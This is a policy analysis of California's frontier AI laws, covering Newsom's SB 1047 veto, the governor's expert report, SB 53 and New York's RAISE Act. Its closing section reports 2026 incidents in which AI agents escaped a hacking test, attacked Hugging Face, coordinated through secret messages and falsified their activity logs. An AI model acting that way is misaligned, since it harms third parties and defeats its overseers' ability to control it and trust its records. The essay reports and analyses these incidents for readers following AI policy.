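Newsom had until 30 September to act on SB 1047. On 17 September he publicly explained his thinking on it for the first time, in an on-stage conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. He wanted rules that support "risk taking, but not recklessness", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He found this hard with SB 1047 because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

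Newsom also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he said. "What can we solve for?" Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he preferred some of the other AI bills on his desk, which he called "more surgical".

Newsom did not reject the bill outright. He felt a responsibility to address "the more extreme concerns", which he noted that even AI's biggest promoters shared, and he hinted that people had exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more worried that California would lose its lead if he signed "the wrong bills over the course of a few years". But that worry was about the combined effect of several laws, which is little help in deciding which one to veto.

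Newsom had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage over whether he should sign the bill. He said that with a bill like this, much depended on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September, and the legislature did not override him. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences. He also said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

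Newsom mainly argued that the bill covered the wrong things. In terms of the first section's inequality, his objections were mostly about q, the share of the risk that this law would remove, and partly about C, the harm it would do to innovation. He did not claim that p, the chance of catastrophe, was negligible. He did not mention open-source developers, although they had been his most specific worry twelve days earlier. He also did not mention the Attorney General, liability or audits, which had dominated the companies' letters.

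#### Small models and the false sense of security

Newsom's first objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* quotes the AI researcher Ashwinee Panda's prediction that dangerous abilities would appear in small models as more developers copied the leading laboratories' use of distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model is not a copy of the larger one, so the bill would not have counted it as a derivative. Inside Global Tech pointed out that the $100 million minimum was fixed, so the state could not have closed this gap by regulation.

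But if small models are dangerous too, that supports a wider law, or a second law alongside SB 1047. The veto left both large and small models without binding safety duties. A gap in a law's coverage justifies having no law only if the law would make the uncovered models more dangerous, for example by making people complacent about them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that large models account for 70 per cent of the risk of catastrophe and small ones for 30 per cent. If SB 1047 had removed a fifth of the risk from large models, the total risk would have fallen by 14 per cent, and complacency would have had to raise the risk from small models by nearly half to cancel that benefit. If large models accounted for only 20 per cent of the risk, the benefit would have been 4 per cent, and a 5 per cent rise in the risk from small models would have cancelled it. Newsom's argument therefore holds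 only if most of the danger comes from small models or the complacency is severe, but he wrote only that dangerous small models "may emerge".

Many commentators did not believe that this was his real objection. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, asked whether a single person in California believed it, and noted that exempting cheaper models kept barriers low for startups. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander put support for rejecting the bill as too lenient on small models at "zero". That was only a slight exaggeration. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had complained in the spring that size was a poor guide to danger, but it had not asked Wiener to regulate small models too.

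In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". These objections are less contradictory than they sound, because someone who thinks size is the wrong test can consistently believe that the bill would burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. That person needs a better test, and Newsom suggested looking at how people use a system.

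#### Regulating by use

Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The journalists Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana illustrated his objection by noting that small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while large ones answer customer-service questions.

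Newsom's complaint about basic functions misdescribes the bill. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a bank that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no safety duties, because those fell on the model's developer. Newsom was partly right, because a company that developed a very large but harmless model would still have had to write a protocol and pay an auditor.

He also presented a choice between a threshold based on size and one based on "the system's actual risks". SB 1047 used both. Size determined who had to run tests, and the results determined which safeguards a developer needed and whether it could release the model. Nobody knows the actual risks of a new model before testing it, so a law that requires testing has to use some other feature to decide which models to test.

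Regulating by use makes sense when the harm depends on the setting. That September, Newsom signed SB 1120, which restricts how health insurers use AI to review whether treatment is necessary. A model that drafts letters well may assess medical claims poorly, so the insurer is the right party to regulate.

The approach is much weaker against the harms SB 1047 covered. Alexander asked readers to imagine that Meta releases a model and al-Qaeda fine-tunes it for terrorism. A rule about use would apply to al-Qaeda, which would ignore it. A rule that takes effect at deployment would also come too late if a foreign government stole the weights during training. SB 1047 required developers to have protections against such theft before training began.

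Some supporters and opponents of SB 1047 agreed that use-based rules could be worse for business than the bill. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, cited a Newsom policy that requires anyone seeking a state contract to document every use of generative AI. Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, expected such rules to grow into something like the European Union's AI Act and to burden the small firms and academics that SB 1047 exempted. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicted that opponents would regret "not accepting the narrow approach when they had the chance".

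#### Evidence about how capabilities develop

Newsom refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what frontier models can do and how quickly that is changing. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure as better examples. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, quoted this passage with approval.

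Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. This is a poor answer, since the drafters' reputations do not show what evidence they used. Newsom could fairly have asked why the bill set its threshold at 10^26 operations, as nobody had shown that models become dangerous there. But Newsom was praising the federal government's evidence-based approach, and President Biden's executive order used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the federal government.

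Newsom also wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". The bill was more adaptable than this implies, because it provided for yearly updates to the computing thresholds and left developers to write their own safety protocols.

The tests and published audit reports that SB 1047 would have required would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Without such a law, the state has to rely on federal scientists, outside researchers and what companies choose to share. Waiting for better evidence before requiring tests is partly circular, because the companies hold much of that evidence.

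#### Whether California should act alone

Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. On this question he sided with Wiener against OpenAI, Pelosi and Lofgren, who wanted the federal government to take the lead.

Other parts of his message resemble the letter that eight House Democrats sent him on 15 August. According to Roll Call, they wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy", and Newsom described the technology itself as "still in its infancy". They also contrasted hypothetical dangers with "demonstrable" ones, as he did at Dreamforce. Critics had made these points all summer, so the similarity does not show that the eight Democrats persuaded him.

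### Whom Newsom trusted

Many opponents of SB 1047 had feared the officials who would apply it, but Newsom did not express that fear. He described the Board of Frontier Models in one neutral sentence. The Government Operations Agency is part of the governor's administration, so repeating the R Street coalition's warning about "regulatory whim" would have meant criticising his own staff. He distrusted the legislature's chosen method of regulation more than the people who would carry it out.

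He put more trust in outside experts, and announced the same day that Fei-Fei Li and two other academics would help the state design better safeguards. Teri Olle, who directs the sponsor Economic Security California Action, found it ironic that Newsom gave this job to Li, an outspoken opponent of the bill, according to White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI. But Hinton and Bengio, who are also experts, had asked Newsom to sign, so respect for expertise cannot explain the veto unless he had some reason to trust one group of experts over another.

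Newsom expressed no particular trust in the companies and, unlike OpenAI, did not cite their voluntary commitments as a reason to wait. But his veto left California relying on those commitments, which Wiener said were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom presumably thought this acceptable for a year or so while the state prepared something better, which is a limited form of trust.

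Jack Clark of Anthropic took the message at face value. He thought a thriving industry needed the core of the bill, which was to make developers write safety policies and have some way of checking that they follow them. He was glad "that Governor Newsom shares this view".

### Reasons to doubt the stated reasons

Wiener said that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was moving through the legislature, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. If so, Newsom never asked him to cover smaller models or to take account of how people use them. Newsom evidently did ask for changes to a bill on driverless trucks. In his veto of that bill, which his office released the day before the SB 1047 veto, he wrote that he had proposed several amendments and that the legislature had not accepted them.

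This is the best evidence that the bill's narrow scope did not decide the veto, but it is not conclusive. A governor may avoid proposing amendments because he would then feel obliged to sign the amended bill. Newsom may also have been undecided until September, as he claimed, and by then it was too late to change the text.

People who welcomed the veto gave reasons that were hard to reconcile with Newsom's. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just objected that the bill left out small models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said California's Democrats did not seem to be trying hard to "show there was some principle here". The investor Marc Andreessen praised Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", though Newsom had endorsed safety protocols and rejected waiting for a catastrophe.

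### The AI bills he signed

Newsom did not object to regulating AI in general. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) counted 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days but listed 18. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also gives 18. Most of the bills concerned specific uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising and digital replicas of performers.

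Two of them imposed duties on AI developers. SB 942 requires large providers to offer tools for identifying AI-generated content. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Mowshowitz noted that AB 2013 has no exception for open models, so anyone who puts one online for Californians to download has to comply. Newsom was therefore willing to place a small burden on open-source developers, despite what he had said about them at Dreamforce.

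None of these laws requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The closest is SB 896, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events. This costs AI companies little. These laws therefore show that Newsom was willing to regulate AI and took catastrophic risk seriously enough to study it, but they are weak evidence that he would have imposed expensive safety duties on the largest developers.

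### Other explanations

Observers who doubted the veto message suggested several other motives, most of them compatible with one another. *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, mentions lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and opposition from California's members of Congress. The table separates what is on record from what people inferred.

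| Explanation | On record | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The state's economy | Newsom said he wanted to keep California's dominance in AI | That SB 1047 would have done much damage to it |
| Lobbying and donations | Opponents hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom; technology executives had funded him | That any of them changed his decision |
| Pelosi | She opposed the bill publicly and praised the veto within an hour | That Newsom vetoed it for her sake |
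| National ambitions | Commentators expected him to run for president | That he feared losing technology donors |

#### The state's economy

This explanation has the best evidence because Newsom gave it himself. He told Benioff that California dominated AI and he did not want to lose that, and he opened his veto message by saying the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state budget gave him another reason for caution. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently helped turn a huge surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to defy the industry behind the largest swings in that revenue.

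Mowshowitz looked at share prices for evidence of whether SB 1047 threatened the industry. On 17 September, the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 per cent on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The shares of companies such as Nvidia, Google and Meta did not move noticeably that day or on the first trading day after the veto.

This test can detect only a large effect. If investors had expected the law to destroy a fifth of a company's value, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about 5 per cent, which would be easy to see. If they had expected it to destroy 4 per cent, the rise would have been about 1 per cent, which is easy to miss on an ordinary day. The test also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the startups, which had no publicly traded shares. It is good evidence against the most alarming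 predictions about the bill, but provides little evidence about moderate costs.

#### Lobbying and donations

Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Ron Conway, an investor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. He was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall attempt. Benioff, who interviewed Newsom at Dreamforce, is godfather to the governor's oldest child.

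These facts show that opponents had excellent access to the governor, but not that access or money decided the outcome. Supporters also lobbied him heavily, and earlier that month he had defied the industry by signing a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress denied that Newsom was too close to the industry. O'Boyle is not a neutral judge, but his organisation did fail to stop the feeds law.

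#### Pelosi and national ambitions

White and Korte described Pelosi as close to Newsom. Even if she opposed the bill to protect her daughter's chances against Wiener, Newsom may have vetoed it for other reasons. No published account reports that she asked him for a favour.

The argument from ambition is even more speculative. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years. She may be right, but a politician with national ambitions could also have wanted credit for a bill that polls found popular, and his opponents would hold the veto against him if a catastrophe followed.

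#### Uncertainty about whom to believe

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and that a veto may have seemed the safer choice when so many companies warned that the bill was dangerous.

This fits Newsom's account of listening to two experts contradict each other backstage, and it means that the veto depended on trust. But a veto is the safer choice only for someone who worries more about harming the industry than about leaving its models unregulated. Hinton and Bengio had also warned Newsom of danger, and by Kousser's reasoning, a governor who gave their warnings more weight would have signed the bill.

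## October 2024 to December 2025: the governor's expert report and the law that passed

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help California design better safeguards. One was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had warned that the bill would harm universities and small companies. She led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice.

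The report was not hostile to SB 1047, although the bill's supporters had reason to expect that it would be. The group's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both asked Newsom to sign the bill. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the public draft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in its final version of 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular law. But Transformer judged that its recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, though without any serious discussion of legal liability.

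### Evidence before a catastrophe

Newsom and Lofgren had both complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Bommasani and colleagues took a broader view of evidence, arguing that governments can rely on simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as on harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

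The report also said that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report did not settle how likely a catastrophe was. It described experts as divided, with some thinking such risks were decades away and others thinking societal-scale harm could arise within months. For that reason it called for "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that make companies produce information the state can use to write later rules.

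The report cited the tobacco and oil industries as warnings. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In both cases, the people who knew most about the danger had a financial reason to hide it. Some commenters objected that AI companies were more open, since they voluntarily published safety reports. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the motives might differ, but wrote that it was too early to know whether the companies' promises would lead to real accountability.

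### "Trust but verify"

The group proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", which would use companies' knowledge without relying on their word. Developers would follow clear standards in publishing how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders would check what they published. Voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosure about measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for disclosure about the effects of their models after release.

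Bommasani and colleagues argued that independent assessors should do part of the checking because they are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers and do not depend on the company for money. But companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw can lose access to the model or face legal action. Bommasani and colleagues favoured a "safe harbor" that would protect people who test models in the public interest.

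Employees could reveal what outside tests miss. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, yet a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy therefore suggested protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. It left open whether to protect contractors too, which would strengthen accountability but cost companies more.

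Finally, developers would have to report serious incidents to the government, while users could do so voluntarily. "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" recommended defining incidents narrowly at first, because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. It also warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that an agency needs staff to investigate what it receives.

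This design addresses distrust of both the companies and the state. It subjects companies to outside checks, while the government mainly collects information and does not decide how to build a model. Publishing companies' safety policies also makes the scheme less dependent on a good agency, because journalists and academics can read them too.

But it does not remove the need for competent officials. Several commenters doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. The first half of the slogan does not work well alone either. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, so independent verification was necessary.

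#### Which developers to cover

A law could select developers by their size, the cost of training, a model's test performance, or its number of users. The governor's expert report favored choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose, but noted practical trade-offs. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, while test results come later and user numbers later still. Outsiders also need a way to check the figure, or companies may decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them.

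The governor's experts concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone because it is a poor guide to risk, though it can serve as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve closer attention. They also advised against generic measures of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. These conclusions gave some support to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but they also supported the bill's basic method of using model size to decide whom to test.

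### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025 to protect whistleblowers and revive CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The legislature narrowed the bill in late August and early September. The table compares the result with the final SB 1047, drawing mainly on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

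| Provision | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers that pass the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million; smaller ones have lighter duties |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
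| Published safety framework | Redacted protocol; the Attorney General could see the full text | Redacted framework, plus a report on each new model; no state right to see the redacted parts |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if the risk was unreasonable | No such duty; large developers must follow their own framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
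| Whistleblowers | Employees | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks; no contractors |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for harm or an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |
| Liability for harm | The Attorney General could seek damages | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
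| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |

SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had requested in July 2024. The law requires each large company to design and publish its own safety framework, follow it and be truthful about it. Anthropic had also proposed the 15-day deadline. But Anthropic had wanted liability to replace inspection, and SB 53 provides for neither. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and Transformer noted that published frameworks could help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

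The new law is stricter in one respect, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty as soon as a company breaks its own framework, without waiting for harm or an imminent risk. This requires little trust in the Attorney General's judgment, since the main question is whether the company did what it promised. It also means that a company can comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it.

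The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He had objected that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added a test of company size, the kind of measure his own experts had advised against. If the exclusion of smaller models had been his main reason for the 2024 veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He could reply that a disclosure law promises less safety and so misleads the public less. Even so, some other difference between the bills probably mattered more to him.

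### Who changed sides

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener had complained in 2024 that the governor's office did not engage with him. This time, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), he thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Li, who had opposed Wiener's SB 1047, joined Cuéllar and Chayes in a statement in the same announcement, which said the new law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

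Anthropic moved from measured support to a full endorsement. In its letter to the Assembly committee, it praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company still preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It also feared that laboratories would be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete unless the law bound them all.

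Dean Ball, the policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, also softened his position. He told Transformer that SB 53 would not relieve most Americans' worries about AI, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

The other large companies did not follow Anthropic. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called the request disingenuous because OpenAI had never set out principles for federal regulation. He suspected it simply wanted fewer bills. Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to resist regulation.

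Business groups differed in how firmly they opposed SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which had both asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, opposed the new bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. With TechNet, another trade group, they wrote that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They doubted that the Office of Emergency Services could protect companies' confidential risk assessments from hackers and foreign governments. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models. That exemption addressed an objection many opponents had raised to SB 1047, that it would crush small firms.

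The committee's analysis lists nine organisations that opposed SB 53 outright or unless amended, far fewer than the 165 companies and organisations that San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted as registered against SB 1047. The committee warned, however, that some groups might not have updated their positions after the last amendments. The analysis also lists more than 50 supporters, including unions and parents' groups that had backed SB 1047. Another supporter, the University of California, had its own interest in the bill because the law makes it the preferred home of CalCompute.

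#### The votes

Opposition fell less among legislators than among lobbyists. The SB 53 results below come from PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, which copies the official history, and the SB 1047 results come from the legislature's record.

| Vote | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The unanimous Senate vote took place on 28 May, before Wiener added the safety duties, so it is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models. The Senate's September vote on the finished bill was almost the same as its vote on SB 1047. The clearest change was in the Assembly, where opposition more than halved. Some accounts, including Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, give the Assembly vote as 45–7. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a floor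 analysis, printed that figure and noted that the roll call was not yet available.

### What critics thought the legislature had traded away

Until late August, SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The legislature removed that requirement, although Newsom's experts had called for independent verification. Transformer fairly criticized the change, writing that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify" because the state would depend on whistleblowers and whatever incident reports it received. In 2026 California partly returned to the subject with SB 813, a separate law on third-party assessments of AI risks, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

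The legislature also weakened the whistleblower clause on which the scheme now relied. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes that narrowed who was eligible. The clause does not cover an engineer who notices a danger but whose job does not include managing critical risks. Ordinary Californian law still protects employees who report illegal conduct. Because SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, that engineer could probably report a breach safely. A contractor, or an employee worried about something dangerous but legal, would be less protected.

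A third change concerned stolen models. The July version required a company to report the theft of its model weights if the theft could create a safety risk. The final law requires a report only if the theft has led to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called theft a "huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure.

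SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far when it later described the law as "post-disaster documentation". But the law's definition of a reportable incident was still too narrow to cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

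Nobody publicly took responsibility for these edits. Wiener's spokesman said that the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part in the discussions, but his staff would not say who asked for which change. Wiener did not answer a public-records request for his contacts with industry, and the legislature declined to release any documents. Anthropic, which gave Wiener technical advice, spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. These facts are consistent with safety provisions having been traded for support, but they do not show who made the trade.

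### A second test of the trust explanation

SB 53 dealt with much the same dangers as SB 1047 but required less trust in state officials. Under the new law, no board would set standards for auditors, and no official or jury would decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The Department of Technology could advise on changes to the definitions, but only the legislature could make them. Opposition fell, as would be expected if distrust of regulators had driven much of it in 2024.

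The result is ambiguous because compliance also became much cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone expected SB 1047 to do 4 units of good and 5 of harm, and SB 53 to do 2 units of good and 1 of harm. That person would oppose the first bill and support the second, even though the second does less good. The harm might come entirely from mistakes by bad regulators, which would make the change in position about trust, or entirely from auditors' fees and penalties, which would make it about money. The person would behave the same way in either case.

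The burden had become so small that Anthropic, in its letter, described the law's requirements as practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Most startups had no reason to fight the law, since it applied only to developers that trained enormous models, and its heaviest duties applied only to those with $500 million in revenue.

Cost still doesn't explain every position on the law. Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar safety practices, so complying should have cost them little more than it cost Anthropic, yet neither endorsed the law. The same companies had divided in the same way in 2024. Ball's position is useful evidence for the trust explanation because he did not run a company that would have to comply, although he may have cared about costs to others.

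The August 2024 amendments are also a cleaner test than this one, because they changed SB 1047 within a few weeks, while the evidence of danger stayed much the same. Between the veto and the signing of SB 53, models became considerably more capable and their makers reported greater risks, so some people may have dropped their opposition because they had become more worried. Federal action also no longer looked like a plausible substitute for state action.

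### Washington, New York and the return of the patchwork argument

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could point to President Biden's executive order and the U.S. AI Safety Institute as signs that the federal government was acting. In 2025, President Trump rescinded the order and the House considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. Many people who had wanted Congress to lead now had to choose between state rules and no binding rules.

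Newsom chose state rules, although his veto message had praised federal experts. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the expert report as California's answer to the proposed ban. When he signed SB 53, his office cited the federal government's failure to enact sensible AI policy. The experts had pointed to tobacco as a warning, because weaker federal rules had overridden stronger state efforts.

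The U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. The ban would also have affected state laws against AI-generated child pornography and scam calls, so the vote does not show that 99 senators trusted California to regulate frontier models. It does show that someone can prefer federal rules in principle without trusting Congress to stop the states first and write the rules later. In December, Trump tried to block state AI laws another way, with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

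Investors had meanwhile organised against state AI laws in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. One of its targets was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June 2025. The act was tougher than SB 53. It required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, including thefts that had not yet hurt anyone, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited releasing some unsafe models.

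Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. In January its sponsors introduced an amendment that copied much of SB 53, cut the penalties by 90 per cent and removed the ban on releasing unsafe models. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who wrote the act with Assembly member Alex Bores, said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incident reports. Ron Conway, the investor who had lobbied against SB 1047 and now backed Leading the Future, had helped Hochul raise money. But she could also have wanted the two states' laws to match for the reason companies gave, to avoid a patchwork of conflicting rules.

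The rewrite offered companies most of the consistency they had asked for, but Leading the Future planned to keep spending against Bores, one of the act's authors, who was running for Congress. This suggests that inconsistency was not the investors' only objection.

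## 2026: AI agents escape testing, and former opponents ask for stronger rules

In the summer of 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI lost control of some of its models while testing how well they could hack. The models were running as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A large group of them left the test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website that had been one of SB 1047's milder critics in 2024.

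### What the agents did

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to measure their ability accurately, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack a real company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

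METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later studied the incident and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May in which agents took over a German website.

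These incidents are evidence of both what the models could do and how well the companies supervised them, but there is little independent evidence about OpenAI's supervision. The company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could set these limits because it had invited the reviewers voluntarily.

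### Why OpenAI had no duty to report the attack

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most incidents that companies must report under the law involve an actual death, injury or catastrophe, and no published account of the attack mentions anyone being hurt. Legislators chose this limit late in the process, when they narrowed some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amended bill.

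A developer must report a model that deceives it even if no one is injured, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would falsify their logs, so this exclusion may not apply, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also requires a report only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could still have argued that it did not. The clause is vague, and the company that might have to report is the first to interpret it.

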